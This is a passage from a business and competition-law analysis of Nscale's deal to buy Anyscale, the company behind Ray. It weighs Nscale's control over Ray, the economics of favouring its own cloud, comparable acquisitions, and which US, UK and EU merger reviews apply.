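Nscale could have a large effect on Ray by reassigning engineers, even if it won no votes on the project's committee. Suppose 50 Anyscale engineers work on the free version and Nscale moves 25 of them to work on its own data centres. The licence and the committee would stay the same, but bugs would take longer to fix. A fault that appears only on Amazon's machines might go unfixed for months unless Amazon fixes it.

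Nscale could also move the boundary between free and paid features. Elastic training, which lets a job continue after machines fail, was one of the paid version's selling points. Ray's developers added the core of it to the free version in April 2026, before the deal. Nscale could keep the next such feature out of the free version for a year, or permanently.

Rejecting a rival's work would be more conspicuous. At Ray's annual conference in August, less than a month after the deal was announced, a Google engineer and an Anyscale engineer presented support for Google's TPU chips in Ray (Wang, 2026, *Ray Summit 2026*). That is a good sign, but they had probably done most of the work before the announcement.

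| Source of control | Nscale could | Nscale couldn't |
|---|---|---|
| Licence | Use Ray's code in closed products | Withdraw versions already released |
| Name and rules | Influence votes through its employees | Change the charter without LF Projects |
| People | Choose what its staff work on | Stop them leaving, or stop outsiders copying the code |
| Paid service | Change prices, features and supported clouds | Ignore contracts that customers have signed |

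Nscale has promised that Ray will remain open source and "community governed", but much of that is beyond its power to change alone. It would have been more useful to promise a minimum number of engineers working on the free version of Ray, or a deadline for releasing new features to everyone.

### Run:ai and Slurm under Nvidia

In April 2024, Nvidia agreed to buy the Israeli company Run:ai for a reported $700 million. Run:ai's software shares GPUs between teams and jobs on a Kubernetes cluster. It was proprietary and worked only with Nvidia's chips. When the deal closed in December 2024, Run:ai said it would open-source the software to reach users of other chips too.

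In April 2025 Nvidia released Run:ai's scheduler as KAI Scheduler, under the same licence as Ray, but kept selling the wider Run:ai platform. A buyer can make software more open and still keep control of the part that customers pay for. KAI's licence lets AMD or anyone else adapt the scheduler to other chips, but they have to maintain their own version or persuade Nvidia's engineers to accept their changes.

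SchedMD, which maintains Slurm and sells support for it, is a closer parallel to Anyscale. Nvidia bought the company in December 2025 for an undisclosed price and promised to keep Slurm open source and vendor-neutral. Slurm runs on more than half of the world's 100 largest supercomputers, according to Nvidia, including some with AMD chips.

Slurm's licence, the GNU General Public License, is stricter than Ray's. Anyone who distributes a modified version must provide its source code under the same licence. Other contributors also hold copyrights in Slurm, so Nvidia would find it hard to sell a closed version, an obstacle Nscale doesn't face with Ray.

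Slurm's governance is weaker, however. No foundation separated the project from its main developer, so Nvidia acquired the team that manages releases and plans new features. A supercomputer centre with AMD chips now depends on Nvidia's employees for expert support, as do CoreWeave and Nscale, Nvidia customers that sell managed Slurm. One year is too short to judge the promise of neutrality. A fair test would be whether Slurm supports new AMD chips as promptly as new Nvidia ones.

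### Neptune's customers had to leave

OpenAI announced in December 2025 that it would buy Neptune, a Polish company whose experiment tracker competed with Weights and Biases. The Information reported a price of less than $400 million in shares. OpenAI already used the tracker to monitor its training runs and wanted the team to work on its internal tools.

Neptune closed its hosted service to outside customers in early March 2026, about three months after the announcement. Those customers had to export their records and move to another tracker. Exporting the insurer's measurements would be easy, because each run produces only a few megabytes, but rebuilding its charts, links to training programs and audit trail would take longer.

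Closing the service, as OpenAI did with Neptune, is the worst of these outcomes for customers. Nscale has a much weaker reason to do this, because it wants a product to sell and OpenAI wanted a tool for itself. If Nscale did close Anyscale's service, customers could fall back on Ray, which is free, whereas Neptune's customers had no free version to use. CoreWeave's record with Weights and Biases, which still works with other clouds, is probably a better guide to what Nscale will do.

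### When users start their own version

Users who dislike a project's direction can fork it, which means copying the code and developing it separately. Redis, a database that keeps data in memory for speed, is a recent example. In March 2024 the company behind it replaced its permissive licence with terms that limited cloud companies' ability to sell Redis as a managed service.

Within about a week, the Linux Foundation launched Valkey, a fork of the last Redis version under the old licence, with support from Amazon, Google and Oracle. Experienced developers moved too, including Amazon's Madelyn Olson, who had helped maintain Redis and now chairs Valkey's technical committee. Valkey's *Leadership* page lists nine members: three from AWS and one each from Google Cloud, Oracle, Tencent, Alibaba, Ericsson and Percona.

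In May 2025 Redis added an open-source licence as an option again, but Valkey's development continued. The company had lost control of part of its community, and the new licence option didn't win it back. The split also made things harder for users, who now have to choose between two slowly diverging versions.

Some Ray users could do the same. Niederfahrenhorst's *Ray Project Update* lists ten open-source frameworks for reinforcement learning, eight of which run on Ray. ByteDance, Alibaba, Ant Group, Nvidia and Z.ai each developed one of the eight. Ant Group, the first major company to use Ray in production, already keeps its own copy of Ray and merges in changes from the main version.

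Microsoft also has the skills. According to Wang, its AI team found that part of Ray became too slow at the scale it needed, and wrote a replacement. The replacement cut the time to start 32,000 workers from 89 seconds to less than 35.

A fork would cost these companies very little. If it needed 40 engineers at $300,000 each, it would cost $12 million a year, or $2 million each for six companies. The insurer could never afford the full $12 million, but it could use the fork for free. The threat of a fork should discourage Nscale from anything as blunt as the Redis licence change. It is less effective against slow neglect, because Nscale may never make a single decision that prompts six companies to act together.

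Companies could also switch from Ray to another framework. Meta's PyTorch team introduced Monarch, which also runs AI programs across many machines, at the 2025 conference where the foundation welcomed Ray, according to InfoQ's *PyTorch Foundation Welcomes Ray, Unveils Monarch for Simplified Distributed AI* (2025). New projects can choose either framework, but moving existing programs to Monarch would take work.

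### Does Nvidia have more control than any GPU cloud?

Nvidia is involved in nearly every layer between the chip and the finished model. Its proprietary CUDA software lets programs use its GPUs, and its NCCL library carries data between them. It employs the developers of Slurm and Run:ai. It also leads Dynamo, an open-source system for serving models on many machines. NVIDIA's *Dynamo v1.3.0* (2026) had 125 contributors. Ray's experimental feature for moving data directly between GPUs can use Nvidia's NIXL library.

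It also finances the companies that are buying software:

| GPU cloud | Nvidia's money | What comes with it |
|---|---|---|
| Nscale | $2 billion of its convertible financing | A class of non-voting shares for Nvidia alone |
| CoreWeave | $2 billion of shares, bought in January 2026 | A plan to test CoreWeave's software for Nvidia's reference designs |
| IREN | A $3.4 billion contract | Future revenue for IREN |

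Nvidia's commitment to Nscale is about 60% of the $3.36 billion round and twice the amount in Nscale's first public filing, as Dina reports. It is only about 4% of the $47 billion that Nscale expects to spend on chips for its West Virginia campus. Most of that spending will go to Nvidia, so Nvidia could get its investment back many times over in sales.

Nscale gets no guarantees about chips in return. It told investors that Nvidia doesn't have to give it priority, good prices or early access to new products. That leaves Nscale dependent on a supplier that could favour CoreWeave or sell directly to Microsoft without breaking any promise.

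Nvidia also has power because it can stop investing. Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive on the day Nscale filed its updated prospectus. His resignation raised doubts about Nscale's funding, and The Information reported that deals at Nscale and another GPU cloud, Firmus, depended on Nvidia keeping up its pace of investment. Huang returned less than two weeks later, according to NPR's *Trump claims credit as Jensen Huang returns to Nvidia* (2026).

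Nvidia has influence over CoreWeave's software as well as its finances. It decides whether CoreWeave's software products, including its version of Slurm on Kubernetes, qualify for Nvidia's reference designs. A reference design is a tested plan for combining chips, networks and software, which other companies can follow when they build a data centre. If Nvidia includes the products, CoreWeave could sell software to companies that never rent its chips. Nvidia also already employs the people who maintain Slurm.

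IREN's contract is about 17% of its $20 billion in contracted value. That is much less than Microsoft's share, but Microsoft doesn't also supply IREN's chips.

The special class of Nscale shares carries no votes, as Rijo reports, so Nvidia can't use those shares to choose directors or block a sale. Every ordinary share will carry one vote. Nvidia may have wanted nonvoting shares because a large voting stake in a customer could attract regulators.

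Nvidia also depends on software it doesn't control. It trained its largest Nemotron 3 model using Ray to coordinate more than 3,000 GPUs, according to Wang. Placing programs that exchange a lot of data on closely connected GPUs made each round of reinforcement learning 13% faster. The result supports Anyscale's argument for joint design, but Nvidia got the benefit without buying Anyscale, which weakens the case that Nscale needed to do so.

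Shared software can also make it easier to leave Nvidia. Ray now supports Google's TPUs, and vLLM's developers are working on support for new chips from AMD and Google. The insurer has less to rewrite when it tries another chip if its code already runs on Ray, PyTorch and vLLM. This is one reason Nvidia might like to own more of the middle of the stack, and Google and AMD will keep paying engineers to work on the open projects in that layer partly for the same reason.

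Nvidia probably has more control over the whole stack than any GPU cloud does, mainly because of its chips and its money. Open-source licences limit what it can do with Slurm or Dynamo, but not whom it supplies or funds. Nscale would have more influence over Ray itself, since it would employ most of the steering committee, but that influence is easier to escape than Nvidia's. An Anyscale customer with a few good engineers could move to free Ray within weeks, while Nscale has planned its West Virginia campus around Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips and can't easily change supplier.

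## Could the new owners favour their own clouds, and would competition law stop them?

Nscale will be able to favour its own cloud once it owns Anyscale, but it would probably lose money by cutting off customers on rival clouds. Giving its own cloud smaller advantages, such as earlier features or faster support, is more likely to be profitable. Competition law probably wouldn't prevent this, because customers can use Ray for free instead and Nscale is far from dominant.

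Competition authorities worry about foreclosure when a company buys a supplier that its rivals or their customers use. The new owner could use that supplier to put the rivals at a disadvantage. The European Commission set out a three-part test in its 2008 guidelines on such mergers. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) uses the same test, and US agencies ask similar questions:

1. **Ability:** Could the merged company harm rivals by withholding the product or making it worse for them?
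2. **Incentive:** Would it make more money by doing so?
3. **Effect:** Would this weaken competition enough to hurt customers?

A foreclosure case requires a yes to all three questions. Authorities also check for the reverse problem, in which the buyer shuts out competitors of the supplier it buys. For example, Nscale could refuse to host software that competes with Anyscale's, but Nscale has only about 0.1% of the cloud market, which is too little for a refusal to matter.

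### What could Nscale do to rival clouds?

Nscale could treat customers who run Anyscale's paid service on Amazon, Microsoft or Google's clouds worse in several ways.

| Step | What limits it | Would customers notice? |
|---|---|---|
| Stop running on rival clouds | Existing contracts and Nscale's public promise | Immediately |
| Charge more on rival clouds | Existing contracts | At renewal |
| Release features on Nscale first | Little, unless a contract sets release dates | Yes, but the delay could have a technical cause |
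| Fix faults on Nscale first | Little, unless a contract sets response times | Probably not |
| Tell Nscale's salespeople how many GPUs customers rent elsewhere | Confidentiality terms and internal barriers | Probably not |

These steps matter only if rivals need the product. Amazon, Microsoft and Google sold cloud computing long before Anyscale existed, and their customers can run Ray, which is free. Nscale therefore has little power over them, though a small GPU cloud that relied on Anyscale for its software would have more to lose.

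### Would refusal pay?

Suppose Nscale makes a $10 margin on the software when a customer runs Anyscale on a rival cloud. If the customer moves to Nscale's cloud, Nscale makes another $60 from renting out chips. If Nscale stops supporting rival clouds, it makes $70 from each customer who moves and nothing from the others.

With 100 such customers, Nscale earns $1,000 before the refusal. It needs just over 14 of them to move to earn as much afterwards:

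break-even share = software margin ÷ (software margin + extra chip margin) = 10 ÷ 70 = 14.3%

Refusal is therefore profitable only if it causes more than one customer in seven to move. Customers who would have moved anyway for cheaper chips don't count.

Free Ray makes it much harder to reach that share, because customers who stay on their old cloud can keep their code and lose only the paid features. Without free Ray, they would have to rewrite their programs for another framework, so many might follow Anyscale to Nscale. The table shows how 100 customers might respond in each case.

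| Response to refusal | If Ray weren't free | With free Ray |
|---|---|---|
| Move to Nscale | 30 | 6 |
| Stay and run free Ray | 0 | 80 |
| Stay and use another product | 70 | 14 |
| Nscale's margin, previously $1,000 | $2,100 | $420 |

The insurer from the earlier examples would probably stay on AWS. Because it has already promised to spend $1 million there, renting its 64 GPUs from Nscale would cost it $160,000 more in the first year, plus $150,000 in engineers' time for the move. If losing Anyscale's paid features cost it $100,000 a year in slower jobs and extra maintenance, using free Ray on AWS would still be $210,000 cheaper in the first year than following Anyscale to Nscale.

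Nscale can also gain from refusal only if it has spare chips. If other customers would have rented the same chips anyway, a customer who moves adds no chip margin, so refusal can't be profitable. If half the chips would have sat idle, the extra margin is $30 and the break-even share rises to 25%.

Nscale's incentive to favour its own cloud could grow when it opens its larger data centres, especially if it has trouble filling them. But a general glut of chips would also lower rental prices, which would reduce the $60 margin.

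CoreWeave hasn't cut off Weights and Biases customers who use other clouds, which fits this reasoning. But it has had few spare chips, so how it behaves when it has empty data centres will be a better test.

### Smaller steps are more tempting

Suppose Nscale instead releases new Anyscale features on its own cloud six months before rival clouds get them. Of 100 customers on rival clouds, two move to Nscale, three switch to free Ray and 95 change nothing. Nscale gains 2 × $60 = $120 in chip margin and loses 3 × $10 = $30 in software margin, for a net gain of $90.

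The break-even share is still one in seven, but it now applies only to the five customers who react. Two of those five moved to Nscale, which is well above that share. Refusal forces every customer to react, including the many who would never move, while a delay mostly affects those who care a lot about the newest features.

It would also be hard to prove that Nscale was doing this on purpose. Engineers have to release a feature somewhere first, and some features might depend on information that only Nscale can supply about the machines. A delay of a few weeks could result from ordinary engineering work, but if every major feature reached AWS six months late, customers would have good reason to suspect that the delays were deliberate.

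### Would customers be worse off?

An authority would have to show that these steps weakened competition between clouds, which would be difficult while Nscale is so small. Even if AWS lost Anyscale altogether, it would still have its own AI services and 26% of the cloud market, and it could still use Ray, which is free.

Some advantages for Nscale's cloud would also help customers. Because Nscale earns $60 from chips, it could drop the $10 software charge for customers who rent from it and still make a good profit. The lower price would put rivals under pressure, but authorities usually count such savings in a merger's favour. They would object more if Nscale made Anyscale worse on AWS than if it made Anyscale cheaper on Nscale's own cloud.

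### Which reviews did the deal need?

Nscale said the purchase needed "regulatory approvals" but did not name them. Nscale's law firm, Latham & Watkins (2026), lists regulatory lawyers in Washington and London and export-control lawyers in Washington among its team for the deal. That would fit filings in both the US and the UK, but large cross-border deals often involve such teams.

| Review | Main test | Does Anyscale's sale qualify? |
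|---|---|---|
| US merger filing | Value above $133.9 million, with no size test for the companies above $535.5 million | Almost certainly, at the reported $1.65 billion |
| US foreign-investment review | A foreign buyer gains control of a US business | Yes, but filing is often voluntary |
| UK merger review | Target has UK revenue above £100 million, or the two companies together supply at least 25% of a product or service | Almost certainly not on revenue, and probably not on share |
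| EU merger review | Combined worldwide revenue above €2.5 billion, plus tests of revenue within the EU | No |

The deal almost certainly exceeds the major US antitrust filing thresholds. Its reported price is 12 times the minimum filing threshold in Skadden's *FTC Announces 2026 HSR Notification Thresholds and Filing Fees* (2026), and three times the level above which companies of any size must file, according to Honigman's *New 2026 HSR Thresholds to Take Effect Mid-February*. Patience suggested that the deal "likely falls below major antitrust thresholds" because its terms were undisclosed, but Nscale may have withheld the price simply because it is a private company.

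The US filing fee for a $1.65 billion deal is $440,000. After filing, the companies must wait 30 days before closing, as Lewis Rice's *FTC Increases HSR Thresholds and Filing Fees for 2026* explains. If the agencies ask for much more information, an investigation can take most of a year.

CoreWeave, another GPU cloud, got through this stage quickly with a much larger deal. It and the data-centre company Core Scientific filed their $9 billion merger for review on 25 July 2025, and the waiting period ended on 25 August, according to MLex's *CoreWeave, Core Scientific HSR waiting period expired Aug. 25* (2025). Core Scientific's shareholders later voted the deal down. The merger was mainly about buildings and power, so it is weak evidence of how the agencies would view a purchase of software that rivals' customers use.

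The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) examines foreign takeovers for risks to national security. Investors from Britain and a few other countries can qualify for lighter treatment, but CFIUS can still review a British company's purchase of a whole American business. Companies often file voluntarily because CFIUS can otherwise reopen a deal after it closes. A full review normally takes up to 105 days, including 15 for a decision by the president.

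That could account for much of the wait since July, but there is no public evidence that CFIUS is reviewing the deal. The committee and the US merger agencies keep filings confidential, so the lack of news doesn't show that the companies are in difficulty or have been cleared.

The EU and UK tests depend heavily on revenue, which young technology companies often lack. Rijo gives Nscale's 2025 revenue as $33 million, so Nscale could pay $1.65 billion for a company and still fall far below the EU threshold. The CMA has some freedom to choose which product or service to measure in its 25% test. It can also open a review up to four months after a completed deal becomes public.

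The European Commission can sometimes review a deal that falls below the EU thresholds if a national authority asks it to, as Italy did with Nvidia's purchase of Run:ai. The Commission looked at whether Nvidia could make its chips work less well with competing software. It approved the deal without conditions in December 2024, partly because customers would still have other software to choose from. Anyscale's customers also have alternatives, and Nscale has no market power comparable to Nvidia's in chips.

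Nscale has been through merger control before, in August 2025, when it and a subsidiary of Aker told Norway's competition authority that they would jointly control three companies set up for their Narvik project. *Simplified notification of a concentration* (Aker Narvik Holding and Nscale, 2025) is a short-form filing, meant for deals unlikely to harm competition.

### What could authorities do?

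An authority that found a problem could block the deal or make Nscale turn its promises into binding commitments. When the chipmaker Broadcom bought VMware in 2023, the Commission feared Broadcom would make VMware's software work less well with hardware from its rival Marvell. Broadcom promised Marvell ten years of access to the technical information it needed.

For Anyscale, a similar commitment could require Nscale to release each feature on every supported cloud within 30 days of its first release. But such promises cover only the problems that an authority foresees. Broadcom later changed how it sold VMware's software, and European cloud companies complained of steep price rises. Its promise to Marvell did not prevent them.

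After the deal closes, the law gives customers less protection. European rules against abuse of dominance and US rules against monopolisation apply only to companies with substantial market power. A smaller company can usually choose which clouds its software supports. US agencies can challenge a completed merger, but this is slow and difficult. The Federal Trade Commission sued Facebook in 2020 over its 2012 purchase of Instagram and lost at trial in 2025.

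Their own contracts would protect Anyscale's customers more reliably than competition law. The insurer could ask for new releases to arrive on AWS on the same date as on Nscale's cloud, a fixed response time for faults, and the right to leave with a refund if Nscale drops support. It has the most bargaining power before it signs or renews.

### The inquiries into Amazon and Microsoft

European and British authorities have been more concerned about the hyperscalers than about GPU clouds. In November, the European Commission (2025) opened three investigations under the Digital Markets Act, a law that sets rules for very large online platforms, or "gatekeepers". Two covered Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services, and the third was about whether the law could deal effectively with problems in cloud computing.

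In June, the European Commission (2026) told Amazon and Microsoft that it provisionally considered AWS and Azure gatekeepers, even though neither met the law's numerical thresholds. *EU set to name AWS and Azure DMA gatekeepers in November* (Stan, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to make this final in November. It is unclear whether the Commission kept to that schedule. Once the decision is final, the companies will have six months to comply.

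Britain has moved more cautiously. The CMA's *Cloud services market investigation*, completed in July 2025, recommended considering Microsoft and AWS for "strategic market status", which would allow the authority to impose binding rules on them. In March 2026, the CMA's board decided not to pursue this for now. In *CMA decision to shelve cloud services SMS investigations raises questions*, Macfarlanes calls the decision a surprise and asks whether the authority is making enough use of its new powers.

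Amazon and Microsoft instead agreed to change their fees for moving data out and to make their services work better with other clouds. Tech Policy Press' *UK Cloud Regulator Opts for Voluntary Commitments, Launches Microsoft Investigation* describes these commitments as non-binding, but they could still help Nscale. If AWS halved its fees, the robotics company in the earlier example would save $225,000 when copying its video to another cloud.

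The CMA also planned to start investigating Microsoft's business software in May 2026, as Computer Weekly's *CMA to launch strategic market status investigation into Microsoft* reports. One concern is that Microsoft's licensing terms restrict competition between clouds, for instance by making Windows Server more expensive to run on AWS or Google Cloud than on Azure. If the investigation began on time, a decision would be due around February 2027 under the usual nine-month limit.

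That case shows how a company can favour its own cloud when customers can't easily leave. A business with years of programs written for Windows Server has no free version to switch to, whereas an Anyscale customer can switch to Ray, which is free. None of these inquiries would restrict Nscale or CoreWeave.

### Needed challengers or lost neutral suppliers?

One view is that these purchases help competition by making GPU clouds more useful alternatives to the hyperscalers. Blocking the purchases could leave the hyperscalers as business customers' only convenient choice.

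The opposing view is that customers are losing software suppliers that have no stake in where customers rent chips. At the start of 2025, a team could buy an experiment tracker, a managed Ray service and cluster-management software from three companies that didn't run GPU clouds. CoreWeave and IREN have since bought two of them, and Nscale has agreed to buy the third. Authorities usually examine such deals one at a time, so they could find each one harmless while the number of independent suppliers keeps falling.

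The first view is stronger for Anyscale now. Nearly all of Anyscale's potential customers are on other clouds, so Nscale needs to serve those clouds well to earn back the purchase price. If a hyperscaler had bought Anyscale, it could have gained many more chip customers by favouring itself. The second view will be stronger if Nscale grows into a large cloud, because it would then have more to gain from favouring its own machines, and the main merger reviews would be long over.
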